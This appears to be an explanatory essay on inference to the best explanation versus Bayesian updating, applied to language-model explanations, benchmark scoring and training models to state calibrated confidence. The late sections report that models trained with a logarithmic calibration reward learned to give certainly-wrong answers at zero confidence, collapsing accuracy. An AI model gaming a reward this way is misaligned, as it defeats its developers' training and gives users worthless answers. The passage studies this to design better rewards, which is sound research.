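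People react in much the same way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

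Kim and colleagues' participants also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. These contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so this result depends on very few examples, but it fits well with IBE-Eval. An explanation that contradicts itself must contain a falsehood, but a consistent explanation can also be false.

A more persuasive explanation is not necessarily more useful to people either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of a prediction led people to rely on it more, without making their decisions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. With persuasive explanations, fewer participants did better than the predictions, and participants took longer to decide, so they were not relying on the predictions without thinking.

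### When a virtue is evidence

By Bayes' rule, a virtue such as simplicity counts in favour of an explanation only if true explanations have it more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of true explanations in some field are simple and 40% of false ones are. Finding that an explanation is simple then doubles the odds that it is true. If somebody learns to write a simple explanation for any answer, 80% of the false ones may be simple too, and simplicity is then no longer evidence of truth.

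An explanatory virtue is therefore most useful when it is hard to give to a false hypothesis. Semmelweis could not decide how many women would die after the students began disinfecting their hands, and Leverrier could not decide what astronomers would see through their telescopes, so their hypotheses could have failed. An explanation that a model writes to support an answer it has already given does not run this risk, because the model can generate premises that suit the conclusion. The explanation may be simple, consistent and broad in scope even if the answer is false.

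This gives loveliness a different role from the one suggested by the idea of lovely but unlikely answers. Loveliness could not explain why models invent birthdays, and the experiments with fictional worlds do not show models choosing the simplest hypothesis. But a specific explanation that fits an answer does make people and model judges more willing to accept it. The experiments did not vary simplicity, scope and unification separately, so they do not show how much each contributes. Readers can most usefully check a premise that the writer did not control, such as what the picture shows, how common the disease is, or what the cited source says.

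## A coin of unknown bias, and Bayesian accounts of explanation

Under Bayes' rule, an explanation gains probability if it makes the evidence more probable than its rivals do, whether or not anybody calls it the best. Some philosophers think the best explanation deserves more probability than the rule gives it. This is hard to judge in examples about diseases or conspiracies, where nobody knows the exact probabilities, but an example with a coin makes the disagreement precise.

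Suppose somebody picks one of three coins at random. One has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, another 0.5 and the third 0.8. You toss the chosen coin twice, get two heads, and want to know the probability that it is the 0.8 coin.

| Coin | Prior | Probability of two heads | Prior × probability of two heads | Bayes' rule | With a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
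| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.269 | 0.203 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 0.213 | 0.688 | 0.764 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.31, which is the overall probability of two heads. Bayes' rule divides each product by 0.31 and gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.688. The last column uses a rule that first adds 0.1 to the product for the best explanation. This raises the total to 0.41 and gives the 0.8 coin a probability of (0.213 + 0.1)/0.41, or 0.764.

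Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind in 1989 in order to attack it. The philosopher Igor Douven later made it precise and defended it. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, rejects the rule and gives its general form:

new P(H) = [P(E | H) × P(H) + f(H, E)] / [the sum of the same expression over all the hypotheses]

E is all the evidence so far, and f(H, E) is the explanatory bonus. In Douven's version, the best explanation gets a fixed bonus and the others get nothing. If several explanations tie for best, they share it. With a bonus of zero, the formula is Bayes' rule. For coin tosses, the best explanation is the hypothesis that makes the tosses most probable.

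### A bet that always loses

Van Fraassen objected that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who follows the bonus rule, however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and van Fraassen learned this one from David Lewis. The argument assumes that you will buy or sell any bet at the price that matches your probability. If you give the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.764, for example, you will buy or sell for £76.40 a bet that pays £100 if you have that coin.

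Before the tosses, you agree that the probability of the 0.8 coin given two heads is 0.213/0.31, or 0.688. The bookmaker therefore buys a bet from you for £68.80, under which you pay £100 if you have the 0.8 coin. The bet is conditional on two heads, so you refund the £68.80 otherwise. The bookmaker also sells you a side bet that pays £7.60 if there are two heads. You give two heads a probability of 0.31, so you pay 0.31 × £7.60, or about £2.36.

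If two heads come up, the bonus raises your probability to 0.764, and you buy the first bet back for £76.40.

| | Two heads | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the 0.8 coin | sold for £68.80, bought back for £76.40: −£7.60 | refunded: £0 |
| Side bet | £7.60 − £2.36 = +£5.24 | −£2.36 |
| Total | −£2.36 | −£2.36 |

You lose about 2.4 pence for every pound of the main bet, whichever coin you have. Someone who follows Bayes' rule would sell the bet and buy it back at the same price, so the bookmaker could not exploit them.

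Defenders of the bonus have several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject, which Douven wrote, Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a benefit elsewhere may outweigh a loss of this kind. Douven has also suggested that you could see the loss coming and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew answers a similar suggestion about a related set of bets. He shows that each bet still looks worth taking by your own probabilities, even counting the bets you have already made. But he agrees that a Dutch book alone is a weak argument, because hardly anyone will face exactly these bets.

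One of Douven's replies is to start from a different prior, chosen so that Bayes' rule itself gives 0.764. But that prior would have to contradict the known chances. Suppose you keep the original probabilities for the possible results, which are 31% for two heads, 38% for one head and one tail, and 31% for two tails. To match the bonus rule after each result, you would have to believe that the 0.8 coin gives two heads about 71% of the time, although the known chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Choosing other probabilities for the results would change where the mismatch occurs but would not remove it. Pettigrew proves a similar result for balls drawn from an urn, with a bonus of any size. He adds that a bookmaker could exploit the switch to the new prior itself if you make it without any new evidence.

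### Reaching the truth sooner

Douven claims that the bonus leads to an answer faster. If the coin keeps landing heads, Bayes' rule gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.79 after three tosses, 0.86 after four and 0.91 after five. The bonus rule gives it 0.86 after three and 0.92 after four. Someone who waits for a probability above 0.9 before announcing an answer could announce it one toss earlier with the bonus rule. Announcing it earlier carries a higher risk of error, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row one time in 16 and five times in a row only one time in 32.

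Douven measured this advantage in computer simulations. As Pettigrew describes them, an urn held ten balls, each violet or green, so there were eleven hypotheses about the number of violet balls. For each hypothesis, Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 draws with replacement. One simulated reasoner used Bayes' rule and another used the bonus rule, and both started with equal probabilities. Douven found the draw at which each reasoner was most likely to first assign the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9. That draw came earlier for the bonus rule whatever the urn contained. The same was true when he counted only cases in which the probability stayed above 0.9 for the rest of the sequence.

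Pettigrew doubts that this measure rewards anything valuable. He imagines a reasoner who learns nothing from the first nine draws. After the tenth, this reasoner becomes certain that the urn contains exactly as many violet balls as have come up, and never changes his mind. If he is ever right, he is right at the tenth draw, so he beats both of the others by Douven's measure, even though this is a terrible way to reason.

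A review of Douven's book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also reports that the bonus rule was typically faster but made more mistakes. The reviewer accepts that speed is sometimes worth a loss of accuracy but finds it unclear whether the simulations show anything about explanation. No hypothesis about the coin is simpler or broader in scope than another. They differ only in how well they fit the tosses, which Bayes' rule already takes into account. The reviewer suspects that the bonus rule amounts to Bayes' rule with a threshold below 0.9.

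In the three-coin example, a Bayesian with a threshold of 0.86 would announce the 0.8 coin after four heads, just as the bonus rule does. But the match is only approximate, because a fixed bonus has a larger effect when the evidence was improbable. If the fourth toss is a tail, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 0.8 coin from 0.79 to 0.60, while the bonus rule lowers it only from 0.859 to 0.854. Like a lower threshold, this version of the bonus makes a reasoner quicker to announce an answer, but it also makes the reasoner slow to give one up.

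Douven suggests that any medical researcher would want to be able to announce an effective treatment before Bayesian competitors do. Pettigrew replies that the researcher should weigh the benefit of an early announcement against the harm of a false one. If being early matters a great deal, a Bayesian can announce the treatment at a lower probability that it works, but the urgency is no reason to raise that probability.

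### Right more often, wrong by more

Pettigrew's main argument for Bayes' rule concerns how well it should serve you across all the decisions you might face. He takes it from a theorem Peter Brown published in 1976. Suppose you will learn something and then choose whatever looks best by your new probabilities. By your present probabilities, you can't expect any other way of updating to lead to better choices than Bayes' rule. For example, after two heads, somebody offers you a £72 bet that pays £100 if you have the 0.8 coin. Under the bonus rule the bet is worth £76.40, so you take it. By the probabilities you accepted before the tosses, it is worth £68.80, so you can expect to lose £3.20.

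Similar theorems apply to people who care only about accuracy. But Douven found that the bonus rule was usually more accurate. He simulated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 draws for each hypothesis and compared the rules after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws. The bonus rule was more likely to have the better probabilities at each of these points for each hypothesis.

The coin example shows how both can be true. One can measure the error in a set of probabilities by adding the squared differences between them and the truth, which is 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others. After two heads, there is a 69% chance that you have the 0.8 coin, in which case the bonus reduces the error by 0.07. The bonus increases the error by 0.21 if you have the 0.5 coin and by 0.10 if you have the 0.2 coin. The bonus rule is therefore more accurate in most cases, but its average error is about 0.01 higher.

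Douven thinks a reasonable person could prefer to be more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a drug with three equally probable effects. Two are slight improvements, and the third is far worse than the disease. Most patients would benefit, but it would be a bad drug to give. Pettigrew also offers a theorem for people who do not simply weigh outcomes by their probability. For any prior combined with a rule other than Bayes' rule, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule is more accurate in total however things turn out.

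### Learning from other people

Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, made a stronger claim for groups. In their design, as Pettigrew describes it, each member of a group draws balls from a separate urn, and all the urns have the same contents. The members update on their own draws, by Bayes' rule or with a bonus, and then learn each other's probabilities. Each member averages their own probabilities with those of everyone whose views are close enough, and the cycle repeats. Douven and Wenmackers tried bonuses from 0 to 1 and different limits on how far apart two members' views could be and still be averaged.

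The same combination of bonus and limit gave lower average error than Bayes' rule with any limit for every urn composition except the four most extreme (zero, one, nine or ten violet balls). When the combination could vary with the composition, some bonus rule did better than Bayes' rule in all but two cases.

Pettigrew objects that the simulated Bayesians used Bayes' rule only for their own draws, and that averaging is not a Bayesian way to learn from other people. Suppose you and a friend have coins of the same unknown kind, and each of you gets two heads. You each give the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.688, so the average is also 0.688. But you have seen four heads between you, which should raise the probability to 0.86. A Bayesian who knows how her friend reasons can work out what evidence he has and add it to her own.

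This example also suggests why a bonus might help a group that averages its members' probabilities. Two people who follow the bonus rule would both say 0.764, so their average would also be 0.764, which is closer to 0.86 than it would be without the bonus. The bonus makes up for some of the evidence that averaging wastes. That could be useful where people do average their opinions, but it only corrects for the mistake of averaging and does not show that the best explanation deserves extra probability.

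Douven and Wenmackers chose averaging because it is the best-studied way to combine opinions. Pettigrew replies that averaging is usually meant to summarize a group's opinion in a single number, not to tell a member what to believe. He admits that working out everyone's evidence would be a chore, but notes that people with the same prior can instead get the Bayesian result by a kind of multiplication.

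### Two answers to the same question

The Dutch book depends on a change of probability over time. Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, argues that a bonus rule can also give contradictory probabilities at a single moment. His argument relies on people explaining the same thing at several levels. For example, a doctor may explain a headache by high blood pressure and also by the habits that led to it.

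The three coins illustrate the problem after one head. If you ask which coin you have, the 0.8 coin is the best explanation and gets the bonus, so the fair coin has a probability of 0.167/0.6, or 0.28. If you instead ask whether the coin is fair or biased, the two hypotheses tie. Before the toss, a biased coin is equally likely to be the 0.2 coin or the 0.8 coin, so overall it has an even chance of landing heads, like the fair one. The hypotheses share the bonus, and the fair coin's probability is (0.167 + 0.05)/0.6, or 0.36. You would give the same claim two different probabilities on the same evidence, whereas Bayes' rule gives one third both times.

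Climenhaga's own example does not need a tie. A coin toss decides which pair of urns to use, and a second toss picks one of the pair. Heads leads to an urn with four white balls or one with four black balls. Tails leads to an urn with two black balls out of four or one with three out of four. You draw a black ball. The all-black urn is the best explanation among the urns, but tails explains the draw better than heads because it makes black more probable (5/8 against 1/2). With a bonus of 1/8, you would be 55% sure of the all-black urn and 64% sure of tails, although the all-black urn is possible only after heads.

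Douven and Wenmackers had tried to exclude such cases by requiring the bonus for "A or B" to equal the bonus for A plus the bonus for B. In the coin example, "biased" would then get the whole bonus, because it includes the 0.8 coin, which gets the whole bonus. Climenhaga replies that the bonus would no longer go to the best explanation, since a biased coin explains the head no better than a fair one.

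Another way to avoid the contradiction is to give the bonus only to complete descriptions of what happened. This works for coins and urns, but a doctor cannot list every combination of disease, cause and habit. Climenhaga admits that one could restrict the bonus to cases where the levels do not conflict, though people often cannot tell in advance which cases those are. His objection is more damaging than the Dutch book argument because it involves no betting, and a gain in speed does not remove the contradiction.

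### Explanation inside Bayes' rule

Many philosophers who value explanation would rather fit it into Bayes' rule than change the rule. Lipton, Samir Okasha and Timothy McGrew proposed that a better explanation has a higher prior, makes the evidence more probable, or both. The coin example fits this proposal. The 0.8 coin explains two heads best because it makes them most probable, and for the same reason its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.688. Henderson (2014), in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that the two approaches are compatible because they capture much the same considerations.

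Explanation could also raise the prior. If you had good reason to give the 0.8 coin a prior of 0.42 and divide the rest equally between the others, Bayes' rule would raise its probability to 0.764 after two heads. This differs from a bonus because you have to choose the prior before you see the tosses. After two tails, the bonus would go to the 0.2 coin, but the prior would still have favoured the 0.8 coin.

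It is less clear where such a prior should come from. Many Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a neighbour who assigns the best explanations even higher priors than you do, but for no reason. If explanation should guide priors, it is hard to say what he should change.

Jonathan Weisberg answers that only some priors are reasonable and that explanation helps to determine which. An old principle says that, without a reason to favour any hypothesis, we should give them all equal probability. But the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the three coins start out equally probable, the 0.8 coin has a probability of 0.688 after two heads. If "fair" and "biased" start out equally probable instead, the 0.8 coin starts at one quarter and reaches only 0.54. Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations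 can favour one division over another. In the example, somebody picked one of three coins at random, which is an excellent reason to give each coin equal probability. Most scientific questions involve no such procedure, and, as the encyclopedia notes, it is unclear how explanation should determine the division in those cases.

Bayes' rule also cannot accommodate every explanatory virtue. In *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, Cabrera (2017) argues that some commonly listed virtues make a hypothesis more informative without making it more probable.

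### Guidance for people who cannot calculate

Lipton and Okasha also saw explanation as a guide for people who cannot work out the probabilities. A person may see at once that one story explains the facts better than another without being able to assign a probability to either. On this view, Bayes' rule is the standard, and judging explanations is a practical way to approximate it.

People do seem to use such judgements. Douven and Jonah Schupbach drew ten balls, one at a time, from one of two urns, and asked participants how probable each urn was and how well it explained the draws. According to the Notre Dame review, ratings of explanation and calculated probabilities together predicted participants' probability judgements better than the calculated probabilities alone. The reviewer objects that people may simply have rated whichever urn seemed more plausible as the better explanation.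 According to the encyclopedia, participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. This doesn't necessarily support the bonus, because people do not calculate exactly, and a preference for good explanations could be correcting some other error.

Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, treats explanatory loveliness as a guide only to how probable explanations are relative to each other. In his example, a detective finds a woman shot dead. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective considers three explanations: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The first explains the missing note better than the second does, and it is more plausible than the third because hired killings are rare. So the detective can judge the first the most probable of the three. To say how probable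 it is, the detective would also need the overall probability of the evidence, which depends on explanations not yet considered.

The same happens with the coins if there was a fourth, two-headed coin that you did not know about. After two heads, the 0.8 coin is 2.56 times as probable as the 0.5 coin, with or without the fourth. But if all four were equally likely to be picked, the probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.33, not 0.688.

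This resembles the bad-lot objection, but Dellsén points out that the problem remains even when the true explanation is on the list. If you do have the 0.8 coin, 0.688 is still too high a probability if you ought to allow for a fourth possibility. He makes an exception where there is good reason to think every alternative would be very poor, as he believes is true of the atomic theory of matter. Otherwise, the detective can use explanation to decide which hypothesis to investigate first, but not when to make an arrest.

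### The kind of explanation to expect

In *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, Lange (2020) thinks that Lipton and Okasha give explanation no role of its own, because the prior and the probability of the evidence already determine how probable a hypothesis is. His example is the observation that Mars is brightest when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. On Copernicus's theory, the Earth is then between the Sun and Mars, so Mars is at its closest. On Ptolemy's theory, Mars moves around a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth, and the observation follows only if Mars goes around the small circle at exactly the right speed.

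If Ptolemy's theory leaves that speed open, it makes the observation improbable. If it specifies the right speed, it makes the observation certain, but the theory then has a very low prior probability. Both versions have the same explanatory fault, an unexplained coincidence, which Lipton and Okasha's approach treats as a low likelihood in the first version and a low prior in the second. Lange accepts that their approach correctly favours Copernicus in both cases, but objects that it gives different reasons for the same judgement.

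This need not trouble a Bayesian. With invented numbers, the open version might have a prior of 0.5 and give the observation a probability of 0.01. The version with the right speed would then have a prior of 0.005 and give the observation a probability of 1. The prior multiplied by the probability of the observation is 0.005 in both cases. Lange's complaint is therefore about how to describe the reasoning and does not change any probability.

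His own, more useful proposal is that experience teaches us what kind of explanation to expect for a certain kind of fact, and that a hypothesis becomes more credible if it offers that kind. If investigators trace every case in one outbreak of illness to the same spoiled food, for example, they have some reason to suspect a common cause in a second, similar outbreak.

Write C for the claim that the second outbreak has a common cause, and H for the hypothesis that everyone ate the same fish, which could be true only if C is. X is the discovery about the first outbreak. If X bears on H only by way of C, then

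P(H | X) / P(H) = P(C | X) / P(C)

If the discovery raises the probability of a common cause from 0.3 to 0.6, it also doubles the probability that the fish was the cause, say from 0.1 to 0.2. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with no bonus, but it works only because H would explain the outbreak in a particular way.

On Lange's account, no feature makes every explanation better. Simplicity may count in favour of a hypothesis in physics and against it in sociology, where simple explanations have often turned out to be oversimplified. This partly answers Voltaire's objection, since we need not assume that the world is lovely, only that similar facts tend to have similar explanations. But the judgement then depends on which earlier cases are similar, and people can easily get that wrong.

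### Does it matter that a hypothesis would explain the evidence?

William Roche and Elliott Sober deny that it does, once the evidence itself is in. Let O be an observation and X the claim that H would explain O if both were true. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, defend the formula

P(H | O & X) = P(H | O)

O "screens off" X from H, which means that once we know O, learning X does not change the probability of H.

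Their example is Joe, a man who developed lung cancer after the age of 50. The hypothesis is that he had smoked heavily before then. Suppose a large random sample shows that 80% of people with lung cancer at that age had smoked heavily (the figure is invented). You should then be 80% sure that Joe did. The statistician Ronald Fisher once suggested that smoking might not cause cancer and that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop it. If so, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer. But 80% of such patients would still have smoked heavily, so the probability that Joe did would remain 80%.

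The same is true of the coins. After two heads, the probability that the coin is the 0.8 one is 0.688, and that figure already includes how well a 0.8 chance would explain the heads. Applying the bonus rule would count the same fact twice.

McCain and Poston accept the formula in cases like Joe's, where we already know the frequencies, but deny that it makes explanation irrelevant. According to a class handout by Payne, *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, they reply that explanatory considerations can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence arrives. This is close to their point against van Fraassen about the weight of evidence. After two heads, for example, you give your coin's next toss a 69% chance of heads, which is the average over the three coins. A friend has a different coin and knows from how it was made that its chance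 of heads is 69%. If each of you then tosses a tail, your figure falls to 60% and your friend's stays at 69%.

This is a real difference between you, but it does not refute Roche and Sober, whose formula concerns how probable a hypothesis is now. A stronger objection is that people often do not know the frequencies. If a doctor had no figures for smoking among cancer patients, learning that smoking causes cancer would give her a reason to suspect that Joe had smoked. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, argues that explanation can count in its own right even though it counts only because of such background opinions.

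The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. How well a hypothesis explains the facts can be evidence about its probability when you don't know that probability, but it adds little or nothing once you have worked the probability out. Lombrozo's students did much the same, relying on simplicity mainly when they did not have the combined probability of two diseases.

### How a language model could get the coin wrong

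These accounts can be applied to a language model's answers, although they don't describe how a model works inside. Suppose a developer explains the three coins to a model, reports two heads, and asks how probable the 0.8 coin is. The correct answer is about 69%. If the model's answer is 76%, we could describe the error differently under different accounts, and further questions could help distinguish between those descriptions.

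Van Fraassen and Pettigrew would look for overconfidence in a favoured answer. A model that behaved as if it added a bonus would give 76% for the 0.8 coin after two heads and 76% for the 0.2 coin after two tails, because the bonus goes to whichever coin is ahead. The developer could also tell the model that the favoured coin would explain the tosses well. Roche and Sober's argument implies that this remark should not change the answer.

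For Lipton, Okasha and Weisberg, the fault could be a bad prior. A model that behaved as if the 0.8 coin had a prior probability of 42% would also give that coin 76% after two heads, but would give the 0.2 coin only 67% after two tails. The bad prior might also show up as an answer of 42% before the first toss. Lange would ask where such a prior came from. It might reflect other puzzles in which the coin was usually biased towards heads, though here somebody picked the coin at random.

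Dellsén's account suggests that a model might report a comparison between explanations as an absolute probability. A model that compared only the two leading coins would give the better one a probability of 72%, which is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25). With a longer list of coins, the difference between this figure and the probability calculated over the whole list could be much larger.

A model could pass all these tests without using Bayes' rule if it had learned the answers to similar problems. A wrong figure could also come from poor arithmetic, or from a stated confidence that has little to do with how the model chose its answer. The tests would still show a developer which errors to correct. A model with a bad prior needs better information about how common things are, and one that overrates the leading hypothesis needs to learn to lower its confidence. But if a model has left out a possibility,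 such as the coin with two heads, lowering its confidence in the 0.8 coin would not reveal the omission.

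## Training a model to state its probability of being right

To teach a model to answer 69% instead of 76%, a developer has to reward the better figure, but most tests don't. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes about the question, some guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" on every test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining.

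This way of scoring can rank a less reliable model first. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right, when told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 21.8% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. For the last row, the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly every question and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its accuracy was lower in the ordinary test because it left questions unanswered when unsure, not because it had less knowledge.

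Grading answers on a finer scale than right or wrong does not necessarily encourage a model to admit uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, only WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests, gives any credit for doing so. Under its instructions, a response that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4 out of 10, and a fair response with some factual errors or fabrications scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

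### Penalties for wrong answers

OpenAI points out that some standardized tests have long taken marks off for wrong answers to discourage blind guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is one point, a question is worth answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for a penalty of nine. With a penalty of three, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. An examiner can create the same incentive as a three-point penalty by giving 75% credit for abstaining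 and no penalty for wrong answers.

A penalty of one point would have reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini would have scored about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question, since misreading an acronym seldom does much harm but overstating how many people a lift can carry may do a lot. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when the rule calls for a best guess and abstain when the penalty for errors is high.

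They tried this in February 2026 with four models and the SimpleQA questions, to see whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell of the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
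|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four models' scores under ordinary accuracy scoring but raises scores under the open rubric. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers changed the check there. They had told the models always to answer, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

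The check also raised every score when the researchers applied a one-point penalty without announcing it. Announcing the penalty mainly helped the models that did not use the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, presumably because they abstained more.

The models still did not abstain enough. With announced penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. This fits Kim and Jung's finding that changing the penalty hardly affected how often models chose a wrong option.

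### Scoring a stated probability

A penalty for wrong answers trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. A stated probability is more useful because each reader can apply a different threshold to it, but the training then has to reward the model for reporting its real probability. Proper scoring rules do this, since a model gets the best expected score by doing so.

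The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, the squared error is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which makes 0.21 on average. Stating 100% gives an average of 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25. If the real chance is p and the stated one is q, the expected error is

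p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The choice of q does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only if q equals p.

The penalty must use the squared difference. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing a model by the plain difference between the outcome and the probability it gives to its chosen option. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would then be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. A model trained this way would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

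The Brier score has a different weakness as a reward. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected error is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is zero. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

### Rewarding correctness and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem by adding a point for being right. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A response with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. For an answer with chance p and an honestly stated confidence, the expected reward is

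p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² grows with p, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it can think of two answers, with chances of 60% and 30%. If it states its confidence honestly, the first has an expected reward of 0.36 and the second 0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns nothing. Exaggerating confidence also lowers the expected reward, to 0.27 if the model claims 90% for the first answer.

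*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a whole family of such rewards, including this one, is closely related to the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 after the model has stated its confidence. If the confidence is below t, the answer does not count and the model scores zero. If it is above t, a right answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. By honestly stating its confidence once, the model in effect decides whether to answer at every possible penalty. The average score over all thresholds is exactly the RLCR reward.

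### Why a logarithmic penalty can reward wrong answers

Another proper scoring rule charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Unlike the squared error, this penalty has no upper limit. A wrong answer costs 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. If the developer adds one point for a right answer, the expected reward for an honest report is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

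| Chance of being right | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With a logarithmic score, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 65%, so the model does better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

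Damani and colleagues showed this with a task much like the coin of unknown bias. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. After training with the logarithm, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. After training with the squared error, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

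The same can happen on realistic questions. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on questions from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy from 63% to 20% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 2% on the hardest. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. But accuracy barely changed on the questions that kept all their paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues also found no collapse when they used the logarithmic reward on similar questions. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, giving the logarithmic reward about a fifth of the weight removed the problem.

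Some of these responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which looks like honest abstention. But nobody chose the 65% threshold, which follows from the mathematics of the reward. A deliberately false answer with a confidence of 0 would receive the same reward. A developer who wants a model to abstain below 65% can set that threshold explicitly with a penalty.

### Results on familiar and new subjects

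Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained a second model with a reward only for correct answers. They then repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems.

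| Test | Right: correctness reward | Right: RLCR | Calibration error: correctness reward | Calibration error: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other benchmarks, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other benchmarks, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On familiar material, RLCR nearly removed miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement only partly carried over to new subjects. On the six other benchmarks, which included trivia, common sense, school mathematics and graduate-level science, the pretrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. The correctness reward made this error worse. RLCR roughly halved it, leaving an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The newer Qwen3-8B also improved less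 on HotpotQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

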